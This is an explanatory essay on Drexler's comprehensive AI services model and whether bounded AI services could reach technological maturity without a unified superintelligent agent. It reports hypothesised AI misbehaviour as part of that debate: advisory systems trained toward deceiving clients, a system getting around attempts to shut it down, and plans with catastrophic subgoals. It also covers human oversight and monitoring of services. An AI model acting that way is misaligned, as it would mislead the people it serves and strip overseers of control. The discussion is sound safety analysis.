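# Could comprehensive AI services reach technological maturity without a unified superintelligent agent?

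## What do "AI services" and "technological maturity" mean?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of AI development in which a growing collection of separate systems, each doing a limited job on request, comes to cover every task that people want done. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to an older picture in which one machine improves itself until it far outstrips humanity and then pursues its own goals. The two pictures raise the question of whether humanity could one day settle the galaxy if it never built that one machine but used AI for everything short of it, including running laboratories, designing engines, writing software and checking proofs.

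A good deal depends on what "everything short of it" includes.

### Services and agents

A glossary on the online forum LessWrong defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler similarly describes a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program.

Drexler's standard example is language translation. The system takes in text in one language, outputs a translation, and is then finished. It can still have broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry helps a system translate a chemistry textbook, and Drexler thinks knowledge of history, psychology and engineering would help too, so the best possible translator might have more knowledge of the world than any person does. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described such a translator as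 a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and said he did not think it was an agent.

Drexler doesn't define "agent" sharply, but he treats a system as one if it makes most sense to think of it as aiming at goals, planning, and interacting with the world. A self-driving car qualifies because it has a destination, plans a route, and changes the plan when a truck pulls out. But the car is also a service, since the passenger picks the destination and the car's goal ends on arrival. So the two categories overlap. Many services are agents with a limited task, and Drexler's model includes the service of building more services.

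A unified superintelligent agent is a single AI system, far more capable than humans in nearly all fields, that pursues its own open-ended goals over an unlimited period. Drexler's closest term is "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which he describes as a distinct, goal-directed system that transforms itself. This agent and the translator could both be superintelligent, but they differ in the scope of what each is trying to do.

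The word "bounded" is the weak spot in these definitions because it sets no upper limit on the size of a task. Designing a spacecraft is bounded because it ends when the client accepts the design, but it might still occupy a thousand systems for ten years. Drexler accepts this, and lists theoretical physics, biomedical research, and the design of spacecraft and new AI systems among the things that a coordinated pool of services could do. Such a pool still counts as a service because someone outside it chooses the task, the budget and the stopping point. A system that could extend its own deadline and raise its own budget whenever this helped would not count as a service.

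"Comprehensive" is also a loose term. Drexler writes of "asymptotically" comprehensive services, though he conceded in the talk that he was probably abusing the mathematical term. He means that the range of tasks the services can do, and their skill at each, keep rising toward some arbitrary limit. The services need not ever cover every task.

### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean attaining capabilities that give a civilization a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Physics and the available materials set that maximum. The definition doesn't require any particular kind of machine.

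In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He pointed out that this could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even while other research continues. Someone who accepts the conjecture can still expect research to stop before people obtain all these capabilities.

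Bostrom's definition complicates the question of whether a civilization can reach maturity *without* superintelligence. Drexler and Bostrom both treat a unified superintelligent agent as something that future engineers could build. If they are right, a mature civilization must, by definition, know how to build one. The question is then whether a civilization can have that capability without using it. Bostrom's account of capabilities allows this. He writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all."

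A civilization that could build a unified superintelligent agent but chooses not to would fall some way below the ceiling on productivity only if the agent would do some useful job better than services could. Drexler thinks it would not. In his view, a world of advanced services could build such an agent as one product among others, but would gain little by doing so. Whether abstaining lowers productivity therefore depends on how good services can get, not on what "maturity" means.

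Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive eventually, partly because general advances in instruments and understanding can make a neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The same should be true of a forbidden route, such as building a unified superintelligent agent. As a civilization approached maturity, the agent would become easier to build, and the civilization would have to keep choosing not to build it.

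### The lower threshold

A civilization may need far less than technological maturity to settle the galaxy. Space-expansion technology is what it would need to send self-sustaining, self-copying industry to other stars. The usual vehicle in this literature is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using raw materials at its destination. A civilization might build one while its medicine and computing are still far from their limits.

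Writers often treat technological maturity and the ability to build von Neumann probes as a single threshold. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts with "a technologically mature civilization capable of building sophisticated von Neumann probes" and estimates that it could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives, most of them as digital minds, assuming nobody else occupies the observable universe. But if the probes come well before maturity, a civilization whose research stalled in between could still spread, and its settlements could keep working on the remaining technologies.

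Bostrom himself sets a very low bar for the capabilities a civilization needs at the start. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on a chapter of the same book, summarizes his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. "Singleton" means a civilization with internal coordination and no opponents, and "wise" means patient and alert to existential risks. According to the summary, present human intelligence appears to be enough. If so, humanity could reach the stars without superintelligence, whether in services or in an agent. That conclusion depends heavily on the conditions, though. Humanity is not a singleton, and patience helps only if research keeps producing results.

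### Three grades of AI use

People who want AI to remain "a tool" can have quite different worlds in mind.

In the most restrictive sense of "AI services", AI consists of narrow tools and humans do the research. A program predicts how a protein folds or searches a million candidate designs, while a scientist decides what to look for, reads the output and comes up with the next idea. Drexler described part of AI research in these terms in 2019. Programs were already finding better neural-network designs than human experts did, but people still had to define the space of designs to search.

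In a world of comprehensive services, by contrast, AI services do every research task, including proposing new ideas, and humans direct the work. People say what they want, choose among the options the services return, and stop what they dislike. Drexler distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. He holds that people can guide and monitor basic AI research from outside its inner loop, without necessarily slowing it down.

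Then there is the unified agent, which directs itself. It chooses the questions as well as answering them.

Much pessimism about research without superintelligence is pessimism about instruments. Roughly, the argument is that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research effort, but the number of people who supply that effort cannot grow forever. Instruments let each scientist do more, but the steps that people still do eventually limit how fast research can go. Suppose a project takes a team ten years, and instruments eliminate nine tenths of the work. The project still takes a year, and better instruments won't shorten it further unless they take over some of the remaining tenth.

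AI services would take over all research work, so research effort could grow with the number of machines, which people can manufacture. A shortage of scientists would then not limit progress, though it might if AI were only an instrument for scientists. Someone who doubts that services could reach technological maturity needs a different argument. Experiments may take time that no amount of thinking can save, but that would delay a unified agent too, so it is no reason to prefer one. Some research may also be impossible to divide into tasks, which would be a problem for services in particular.

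### Why people ask

How much humanity would lose by forgoing superintelligence for good depends on how far it could get without it, and some people now want to forgo it for a very long time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) discusses the best known of these proposals, from the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They call for a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms worldwide, though Bostrom adds that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. A ban that broad would also stop AI services from developing better AI services. It would leave humanity with instruments, so evidence that comprehensive services could reach the stars would do little to show that humanity could accept the ban without losing much.

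Milder proposals come from inside the industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the two as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their refusal is conditional, since the limits could loosen as confidence in safeguards grows.

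Bostrom's arithmetic gives an idea of how much turns on the alternative. He considers only people alive today, and supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold death rates at roughly those of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Compared with never launching, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

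(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result is very sensitive to the 40. If AI services could develop medicine that gave people 700 years, the same inequality would tolerate a risk of at most 50%, and if services could match the full 1,400, it would tolerate none. Bostrom treats this as a first simple model and goes on to vary it, including cases where life expectancy rises without advanced AI.

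For people who also count future generations, what matters most is whether expansion into space ever happens. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* concludes that utilitarians should care more about the probability of eventual colonization than about its speed. On that view, a world of AI services would lose comparatively little by developing the technology for space expansion late, but nearly everything by never developing it.

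### Three claims

A yes to the original question requires three things to be true.

1. Services can do every research task that a unified agent could do.
2. Research by services gets far enough, which means to space-expansion technology at least and, for the stronger version of the question, to technological maturity.
3. The arrangement lasts. Nobody builds the unified agent for as long as the research and the settling take, even though building it becomes possible along the way.

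These are linked, because the slower the research goes, the longer the restraint has to hold. If services turn out to be unable to do a handful of research tasks, people may be able to do them instead, but then the world becomes more like the one with instruments, and the pace depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. A stall doesn't always count in favor of the agent. If research stops because nothing useful is left to find, or because the next decisive experiment would need more energy than anyone can collect, a unified agent would stop in the same place, and humanity would have lost nothing by doing without it.

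## How could bounded services do all the research an agent could?

The claim that services can do every research task a unified agent could do comes from Drexler's 2019 report, which he compiled from documents he had shared with AI safety researchers since 2016. He first considers what work research involves, then asks what kind of machine is needed to do it.

### Automating AI research

His central argument is a short syllogism:

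1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
2. The tasks in AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all the tasks in AI research.

Drexler assumes the first premise, introducing it with the words "by hypothesis". The second premise is true almost by definition, so the conclusion is only as secure as the first.

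Although the conclusion is only about AI research, the hypothesis also covers the other research needed to reach other stars, such as designing new materials and engines, because those are human tasks too. AI research gets special attention because it produces tools for every other field. Once services do most of it, each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, and new services for materials science or engine design can appear faster than human programmers could write them.

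No system has to rewrite itself for AI research to produce better AI. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. Later writers often pictured a single system doing this to itself. Drexler points out that AI research is a set of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires competence at everything. A chip-design service can produce a faster chip, and a training service can use that chip to produce a better chip designer. Each system stays fixed while it works, and the improved version is a separate product.

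Here Drexler relies on a distinction between learning and competence. A human expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, at least for a while. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a model and then release a version that no longer changes. They can also pool what many copies encounter, as when a fleet of self-driving cars sends one development center millions of miles of experience a day.

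The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not fully convinced. In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, he objected that people worry about systems that keep learning or planning while they run, and that a system with external memory might do this even after its developers stop training it. His objection is more about how predictable services would be than about how much research they could do.

Drexler also argues that a system would have to be good at building AI systems before it could improve itself into a superintelligent agent. Its developers would therefore have strong AI-building technology before the agent existed, and they could use it to build ordinary services. If he is right, any civilization able to build the agent could have built the services instead, and probably sooner.

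### The service of developing services

Any fixed catalog of services would leave some tasks out. Drexler argues that developing a new service is itself a task that a service can do. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

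When a client asks for something new, development services interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, propose ways to do the job, build and test a system, and upgrade it after seeing it in use. No single service needs every skill. For example, one service can translate while a different one builds translation systems. Development services are themselves built by other development services. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite", since such services can help build one another's replacements.

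He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers some of them. A request to predict how a known alloy ages under radiation lands on an existing tile, and the matching service answers it. A request about an unfamiliar alloy might land in a gap between tiles. It then goes to a broader but slower service, a "metalearning" system that can train a new predictor for tasks of that general type. If that fails, the request passes to research services that search for new model designs, training methods and data sources. Each fallback covers more tasks but needs more time, computing power and data before it gives a first answer.

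Finding the right service for a task looks feasible. Deep-learning systems often represent things as long lists of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists, and Drexler suggests representing tasks and services the same way. By 2017 an algorithm could find 100 near matches among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a pool of billions.

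Tasks unlike anything done before are a harder case. In the discussion beneath Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates on AI safety, asked how anyone would build a service to forecast how disruptive a new technology will be. History provides few examples to train on, and what they show might not apply to new technologies. Dai added that a general-purpose reasoner might manage it but could also replace many of the narrower services. Shah admitted he couldn't really say how to build the forecaster. He took Drexler's model as an extrapolation from how AI has progressed so far.

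Dai's general reasoner could still count as a service if it answered bounded questions and then stopped. But his question shows how much depends on the last fallback, where research services have to handle tasks that have no useful precedent. For some of those tasks, they would have to order experiments to get any data. Drexler explains which services would receive such tasks but doesn't show that those services would succeed.

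### What would an agent add?

Drexler considers two reasons why a unified agent might be unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI might turn into agents whatever its developers intended. He answers this with his account of research as many separate jobs. The second is that an agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it.

He replies that people value AI for particular results, such as a proof, a treatment or a spacecraft design, and that no single result requires every possible skill. A client with varied needs requires a general way of adding skills, which development services provide. An agent would need the same machinery for acquiring skills, he argues, because combining the functions in one system doesn't remove any of them.

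He also sees disadvantages in packaging the parts as one agent. When the parts are separate, engineters can test each one, reuse the ones that work, and have independent systems compete with and criticize each other. Some theorists have argued that highly capable agents with the same knowledge and objectives would converge on the same judgments. If so, several copies of an agent would provide little independent checking.

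Shah disagreed about performance. He expected services to come first, but thought a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. He based this on deep learning, where he thought a system trained "end to end", directly from input to final output, tends to beat one that engineers assemble from designed parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

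Drexler said in his talk that his model is compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because that is a method of producing services. One network could learn the whole job of translation and still be a service. The remaining disagreement is about how large a job developers should train as one piece, and whether some research can't be divided at all. If services could do every task, but more slowly, Shah could be right and the civilization would still get the same technology later. Only a task that services could never do would lower the level of technology they can reach.

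Drexler still expects curiosity and long-standing ambition to keep people interested in agents, and thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the questions Drexler says little about.

### Would a set of services amount to one agent?

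Partly because of a theorem in decision theory, some people in AI safety have more or less assumed that any sufficiently capable set of services would automatically behave as one agent. If they were right, nobody could have the services without the agent.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency, then the agent acts as though it had a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. It chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility,

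Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *u*(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of outcome *x*<sub>i</sub> under that option. The worry is that a highly capable system would have consistent preferences, and would therefore steer the whole future toward whatever scores highest.

Drexler thinks the theorem implies far less than this. A system satisfies the conditions if it never acts or is indifferent between all outcomes, and a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. We can therefore infer very little from a system's consistency about how far its goals extend. He also cites Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a small goal, such as completing one design within a budget.

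Groups are a separate matter, because consistent members don't always make a consistent group. The Condorcet paradox from voting theory is a simple example. Suppose three review services rank three engine designs:

- Reviewer 1 prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Reviewer 2 prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Reviewer 3 prefers C to A, and A to B.

Each reviewer has a utility function, but if they vote on pairs, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the panel would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

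Drexler adds that a client can talk to one service without talking to its competitor, which would make no sense if the two were a single entity. He also sees conflict among services as useful, since a critic is supposed to try to defeat proposals.

These points show that a set of services need not be a unified agent, but not that it will never become one. Drexler accepts that someone could combine services into a unitary agent, and that evolutionary pressures could produce troublesome agent-like behavior that nobody intended. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Whether the services remain distinct from a unified agent therefore depends on how people design and monitor the system.

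### Designing a spacecraft

Drexler works through engineering design in some detail because it seems to require modeling the world, making plans and talking persuasively to humans, which are the abilities that make people nervous about agents. His scheme is generic, but for a space probe it would go roughly as follows.

1. People say what they want. A conversational service takes in their words, sketches and references to earlier craft, and turns them into an informal concept. The people decide the probe's purpose and how much they will spend.
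2. Another service converts the concept into a technical specification, with limits on mass, power, temperature and so on. Where demands conflict, it asks which ones matter more, and people decide.
3. Design services generate candidates, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again. No human has to take part in this loop. Drexler expects separate specialists for structures, circuits, chemistry and overall architecture, since their methods differ. Useful designs go into a shared library for later projects.
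4. Competing services look for faults in the best candidates. They can consult models that predict human approval and disapproval, which helps them catch a side effect that nobody thought to forbid.
5. People choose among the surviving designs, or reject them all. One probe might be cheap and slow while another arrives sooner at a higher risk of failure.
6. Services manage construction and testing within a fixed budget and schedule. People approve large expenditures and hazardous tests.
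7. Monitoring services compare the probe's performance with the predictions. People decide whether to change the plan, and the developers of the design services use the results to improve them.

Human engineers already divide the work in much this way. Drexler regards the human decisions as part of the design process, since its purpose is to find out what people want and give it to them.

The choice in step 5 is an obvious place for something to go wrong, because the systems proposing the designs may be far better at persuasion than the people choosing. Drexler's remedy is for developers to reward an advisory system for the value a design would have if the client accepted it, whether or not the client does. Suppose a design would be worth 100 units if built and nothing if rejected, and an honest description gives it a 40% chance of acceptance while a misleading one gives it 90%. If developers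 reward actual results, the system's expected reward is 40 units for the honest description and 90 for the misleading one, so training pushes it toward deception. Under Drexler's remedy, the reward is 100 units either way, so manipulation gains nothing.

That removes one incentive to mislead, but the estimates can still be wrong. Drexler also warns that competition for customers could favor appealing advice over sound advice.

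Dai raised a different problem, that someone might ask a planning service for a plan to cure cancer and get one that involves human extinction, even though the planner had only a bounded task. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the planner, which he thought made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't say exactly why. The spacecraft scheme gives some reason to agree, since critics and people examine the plan before anyone acts on it. But much depends on that examination, and if a design were too complicated for any human to follow, the people in step 5 would be relying on other services' descriptions of it.

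### Does oversight slow research?

Having people in most of the seven steps might slow the work. Drexler claims only that people can oversee basic AI research without slowing it, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and tools for building AI. Its outputs don't act on the world until someone puts them into an application. A poor training algorithm, for example, wastes computing power but doesn't crash a spacecraft. People can therefore steer the research by testing finished components and feeding the scores back. They also monitor where information and computing resources go, and what the new components can do, so they can step in before anyone deploys something dangerous.

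This reasoning doesn't automatically extend to research on starships. Researchers have to run a new reactor or engine to test it, and a test can destroy equipment or kill people. Drexler treats such work separately and says that applications will often need extensive human involvement. In his discussion of biomedical research, he says that investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use require strong oversight, and that the law usually demands it. AI could make this oversight more efficient by describing a proposal's likely consequences and flagging the parts that people would care about, but some delay would remain.

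The delay from human decisions may not matter much to how far services can eventually get. If a research program required a thousand decisions, made one after another and each taking a week, they would add about 19 years. A company racing a rival might find that intolerable, but a civilization trying to settle other stars could probably accept it, provided that nobody built the unified agent in the meantime.

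### The 2026 restatement

Drexler, now a senior research fellow at the policy institute RAND Europe, restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026). The essay condenses 27 articles he wrote over two years. He notes that Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarized their core, and that he steered the revisions and edited the result.

He now describes intelligence as a resource. On this view, asking what "the AI" will want is like asking what a country's engineering talent will want. That talent is plentiful, people apply it to many different projects, and it has no purpose of its own. Intelligence provides "implementation capacity", his term for the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems on a large scale. This includes factories and operations as well as research, and any civilization would need all three to build starships.

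In the essay, Drexler proposes organizing large projects the way human institutions do. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out limited tasks with set budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plan can change. He points out that "no unified agent controls the whole, yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon." He argues that AI systems could fill each of these roles, with humans making the main choices with advice from AI.

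The proposal is broadly the same as in 2019, with more emphasis on roles and less on specialized systems. Drexler had already noted in an essay on "open agencies" that dividing work into roles doesn't require a separate system for each, since one very capable model could fill several.

The Moon example is good evidence that a project can exceed what any participant understands, but weaker evidence that the participants could be bounded services. Each engineer in a space program was a general-purpose agent who could notice that an instruction made no sense and sort it out. Institutions may depend on a lot of this unassigned work. Drexler can reply that a capable model would notice the problem too, and that reporting it is a bounded task. That is plausible, but it is a claim about future AI systems that we can't settle from the history of spaceflight.

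### What the argument leaves open

Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler as mapping what people could build, and not quite as predicting what they will build or prescribing what they should. A claim about what is possible is the right kind for asking whether services could reach technological maturity, but Drexler's claim still depends on the hypothesis that AI can automate any human task.

Drexler has some evidence for this. In his talk, he recalled that a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had told him that tuning the settings of a neural network would always need human judgment. DeepMind then published a method that tuned them better than people did. More recently, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, the leading American AI companies have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. These cases make the hypothesis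 more believable for work on computers. They are weaker evidence about laboratory work, or about the rare ideas that open up a new field.

He also tries to show that computing power is no obstacle. For a given task, he divides the share of the brain's activity that the task would take up by the share that it takes up of a machine running at one petaflop (10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second), which cost about $150,000 in 2017. Speech recognition used about one millionth of such a machine. If the same work would occupy a thousandth of the brain, the machine has

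10<sup>−3</sup> / 10<sup>−6</sup> = 1,000

times the brain's capacity. His estimates for various tasks range from 10 to 1,000. The brain shares are educated guesses, however, and he acknowledges that estimates based on simulating neurons in detail can put the same machine far below a brain. Even if he is right, enough hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the software.

Even if the hypothesis is true and AI eventually automates each task, there may never be a time when it has automated all of them. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay, Drexler observes that automating routine work makes new tasks possible. Imagine that 100 new research tasks appear every year and that each takes ten years to automate. Every task eventually gets automated, but at any moment there are about 1,000 that only people can do. If faster development of services cut the ten years to one,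 the backlog would shrink to about 100. To eliminate it, services would have to handle new tasks as soon as they appeared, which is what the service of developing services would ideally do.

Drexler's phrase "asymptotically comprehensive" doesn't specify how long automating research would take. If AI halved the human share of research work every year, that share would fall below 1% in seven years, but at one halving every 20 years, this would take 140 years. Both paths approach full automation, and the syllogism gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. In the same essay, Drexler calls comprehensive automation of research "a question of timelines, not outcomes", and says that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would be a revolution. A few tasks that are hard to automate could therefore hold back the rest of research for a long time.

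At its strongest, the argument shows that for any research task a unified agent could do, some set of services could do it too. That would be true even if neither could reach technological maturity, so the argument gives no reason for someone who thinks both would stall to change their mind. But someone who already expects a unified agent to reach maturity would have good reason to expect the same of services, though perhaps later.

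Drexler is optimistic about stalls. He writes in the 2026 essay that bottlenecks that seem binding "will often be broken", because AI can split up a large job, replace a whole process instead of speeding up its parts, or bypass an organization that won't change. These are good ways around slow institutions and clumsy procedures, but they would help less with an experiment that takes 50 years to give a result, or a machine that physics doesn't allow.

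## Can all research be divided into bounded tasks?

Drexler's picture of research as many loosely connected jobs would fail if some discoveries required one mind to hold the whole problem at once. For example, a physicist might connect an odd reading in one experiment with a symmetry she met years earlier in an unrelated theory. A manager who had given the experiment to one specialist and the theory to another would have had no reason to put them in touch. If enough research is like this, AI services could do nearly all of it and still never reach technological maturity.

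### Ngo's critique

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do all of them. But he doubted that the services could stay separate and still compete.

His example was the critique itself. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and essays and that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would divide the work of understanding an idea like that, or how one service would pass its understanding to another that wrote essays.

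Ngo accepts that a mind can have parts, but he doubts that humans can specify or even understand those parts without making the system much worse. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so he expects a system shaped freely by training to outperform one that engineers designed. He also points out that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the brain, and we can't infer anything about a system's safety from the fact that it is made of services.

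Ngo also argues that services would tend to merge. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. Spotting a flaw in an argument, for instance, is as useful in chemistry as in engine design. If many services need the same faculties, one system with all of them should be more efficient than many systems with their own copies. It would be more efficient still if it could pick up new tasks as fast as a person does, without retraining, but he thinks such a system would no longer be a service.

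A coordinator has to decide which services to use on a new problem and how to combine their results. Ngo expected this to take a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning, and training on episodes long enough to cover a complicated plan. If such a system had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the coordinator can itself consist of bounded services, and Shah said he would reply the same way. Ngo and Shah both thought the disagreement then came down to how well tasks can be broken down.

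These arguments create a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Dividing a large engine project into a million small tasks would let anyone check each task, but planning how the results fit together would be very difficult. Dividing it into ten tasks would make the planning easy, but each task would then be a long stretch of open-ended work by a very capable system.

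### One system or many?

Shah expects developers to build modular systems first, because those need less data and computing power, and opaque, well-integrated systems to gradually replace them. As evidence, he cites the success of end-to-end training, academics who move between fields and make contributions that specialists miss, and psychology, where a huge amount of research has produced explicit theories that are still much worse than our intuitive understanding of other people. He suspects that humans tackle large projects in a structured way only because brains are small.

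Drexler returned to his point that an agent needs the same machinery as a set of services. Developers could integrate services by letting them exchange long lists of numbers instead of words, and by jointly training those that often work together. He also expects most skills to have few direct links, as with organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek.

Drexler considers clearly defined communication channels between services an advantage, because people can then work out what each service could know. Shah pointed out that this advantage shrinks as the services become more integrated. A participant in the discussion suggested testing how much integration is useful by connecting the inner layers of two networks that do different jobs, such as playing a video game and translating Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

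Shah favors integration, but he expects a structured system to do better than an integrated one on problems unlike those in its training data. Frontier research consists largely of such problems, so his case for integration is weaker for research than for translation or image recognition.

Ngo seems to have been mostly right about shared faculties. In most of the experiments described below, the managers, programmers and reviewers are copies of one general model with different instructions. But merging the faculties hasn't removed the limits on tasks. One capable model can fill several roles, as Drexler noted, and each job can still end when the client has an answer. To conclude that a general system is no longer a service, Ngo would need to show that generality changes the system's goals.

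People usually answer the claim that someone must understand the whole by pointing to human institutions. Drexler's example is the Moon landings. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the iPhone relies on contributions from about a billion people. Manufacturing is an easy case, though, because somebody already knows how to make each part. Large physics experiments are a better example, since thousands of people divide up the detector, the software and the statistics and still discover new particles. But the same doubt applies to them as to the Moon landings, because each physicist is free to follow a hunch outside their own job.

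### Do long projects require goals?

The AI-risk writers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the stronger claim that the ability to finish long, novel projects is hard to separate from being goal-directed. If they are right, services could finish such projects only by becoming the kind of agent that people hoped to avoid.

Soares uses "want" in a behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to seem reasonable if the blender crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

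The argument is that long projects run into surprises, and a system that turned to something else at each one wouldn't finish. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to its target, which is what Soares means by "wanting".

Soares argues that it would be impractical for an AI to write a whole research plan in advance, for people to check and services to carry out in pieces, because the plan would be far too big. If a project involves 20 experiments in a row and each has three possible results, a complete plan needs 3<sup>20</sup> branches, or about 3.5 billion. The AI would also have to work out what to conclude from billions of results that never happen. Running a reasoner that interprets the actual results as they arrive takes much less work, but people then have to trust the reasoner.

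Soares adds that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. A system that is good at getting around obstacles might also try to get around an attempt to shut it down. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2021 debate with Ngo, where he linked the danger to the deep patterns of thought that solve hard problems.

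The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without having X as a goal, and that it would answer about Y if asked about Y instead. A laboratory could also avoid the oversized plan by asking again after every experiment. The persistence would then come from the people or procedure that kept asking. Another participant described a way to train such a system, in which a human grades each hour of an AI's work by how well its actions seem to serve a six-month objective. The AI might learn to take actions that look sensible to the grader without acquiring a six-month goal of its own. He acknowledged that this might reduce performance somewhat.

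Asking for advice step by step doesn't make the advice safe. One speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger comes from how hard the search is, not from the AI making decisions, which is where people look for it. Someone who needs a very powerful plan has to search for one that doesn't also kill everyone, and that search is difficult to specify whether the AI carries out the plan or only prints it. This is a serious problem for anyone who would act on the plan, but it isn't a reason to think services couldn't produce it.

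Soares's claim fits some kinds of research better than others. A proof can be extremely difficult, but nothing in the outside world interferes with it halfway through. A 30-year laboratory program, in which equipment breaks and results contradict the theory behind the next experiment, is much closer to what Soares describes. One commenter was inclined to accept the argument for planning but not for design.

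The claim that AI systems can't do some tasks until they want things is also hard to test. Christiano asked for an example of such a task, and argued that AI systems' growing success at long tasks should already count against the claim. Soares's side can reply that those tasks weren't novel enough. As one test, Soares has suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and seeing whether it can invent certain later proposals for what a superintelligent machine should aim at.

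### When dividing a task helps

The decomposition part of the dispute is easier to test, and since 2025 several groups have compared single AI agents with teams. The mathematical results seem at first to contradict each other. Some prove that one agent with the same information and computing budget will always do at least as well as a team, because a summary passed between agents can lose information but can't add any. Others prove that the benefit of using a team grows as tasks get longer.

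*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) attributes much of the conflict to each side's assumptions. The proofs in favor of one agent assume that it makes perfect use of everything it has read, but real language models make more errors as their input gets longer. Dividing a task lets each agent start with a shorter input, but the handoff between agents can lose information. Division therefore helps when the errors it avoids outweigh the errors it adds.

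Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. If an agent's chance of error at step *t* is ε<sub>t</sub> and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is

(1 − ε<sub>1</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − ε<sub>L</sub>)

for a ledger of *L* transactions. In the example, a fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong, but an agent that has been working since the start gets 5% wrong by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff costs about 2%. On these assumptions, one agent would get through 100 transactions without an error about twice in 100,000 attempts. A relay of 20 agents doing five transactions each would manage it about one time in six.

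Those figures are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real version. They measured how fast one model's errors grew and how much a handoff hurt performance, and predicted that a relay of five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. The relay did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one task with one model, and no ledger short enough for the single agent to do better.

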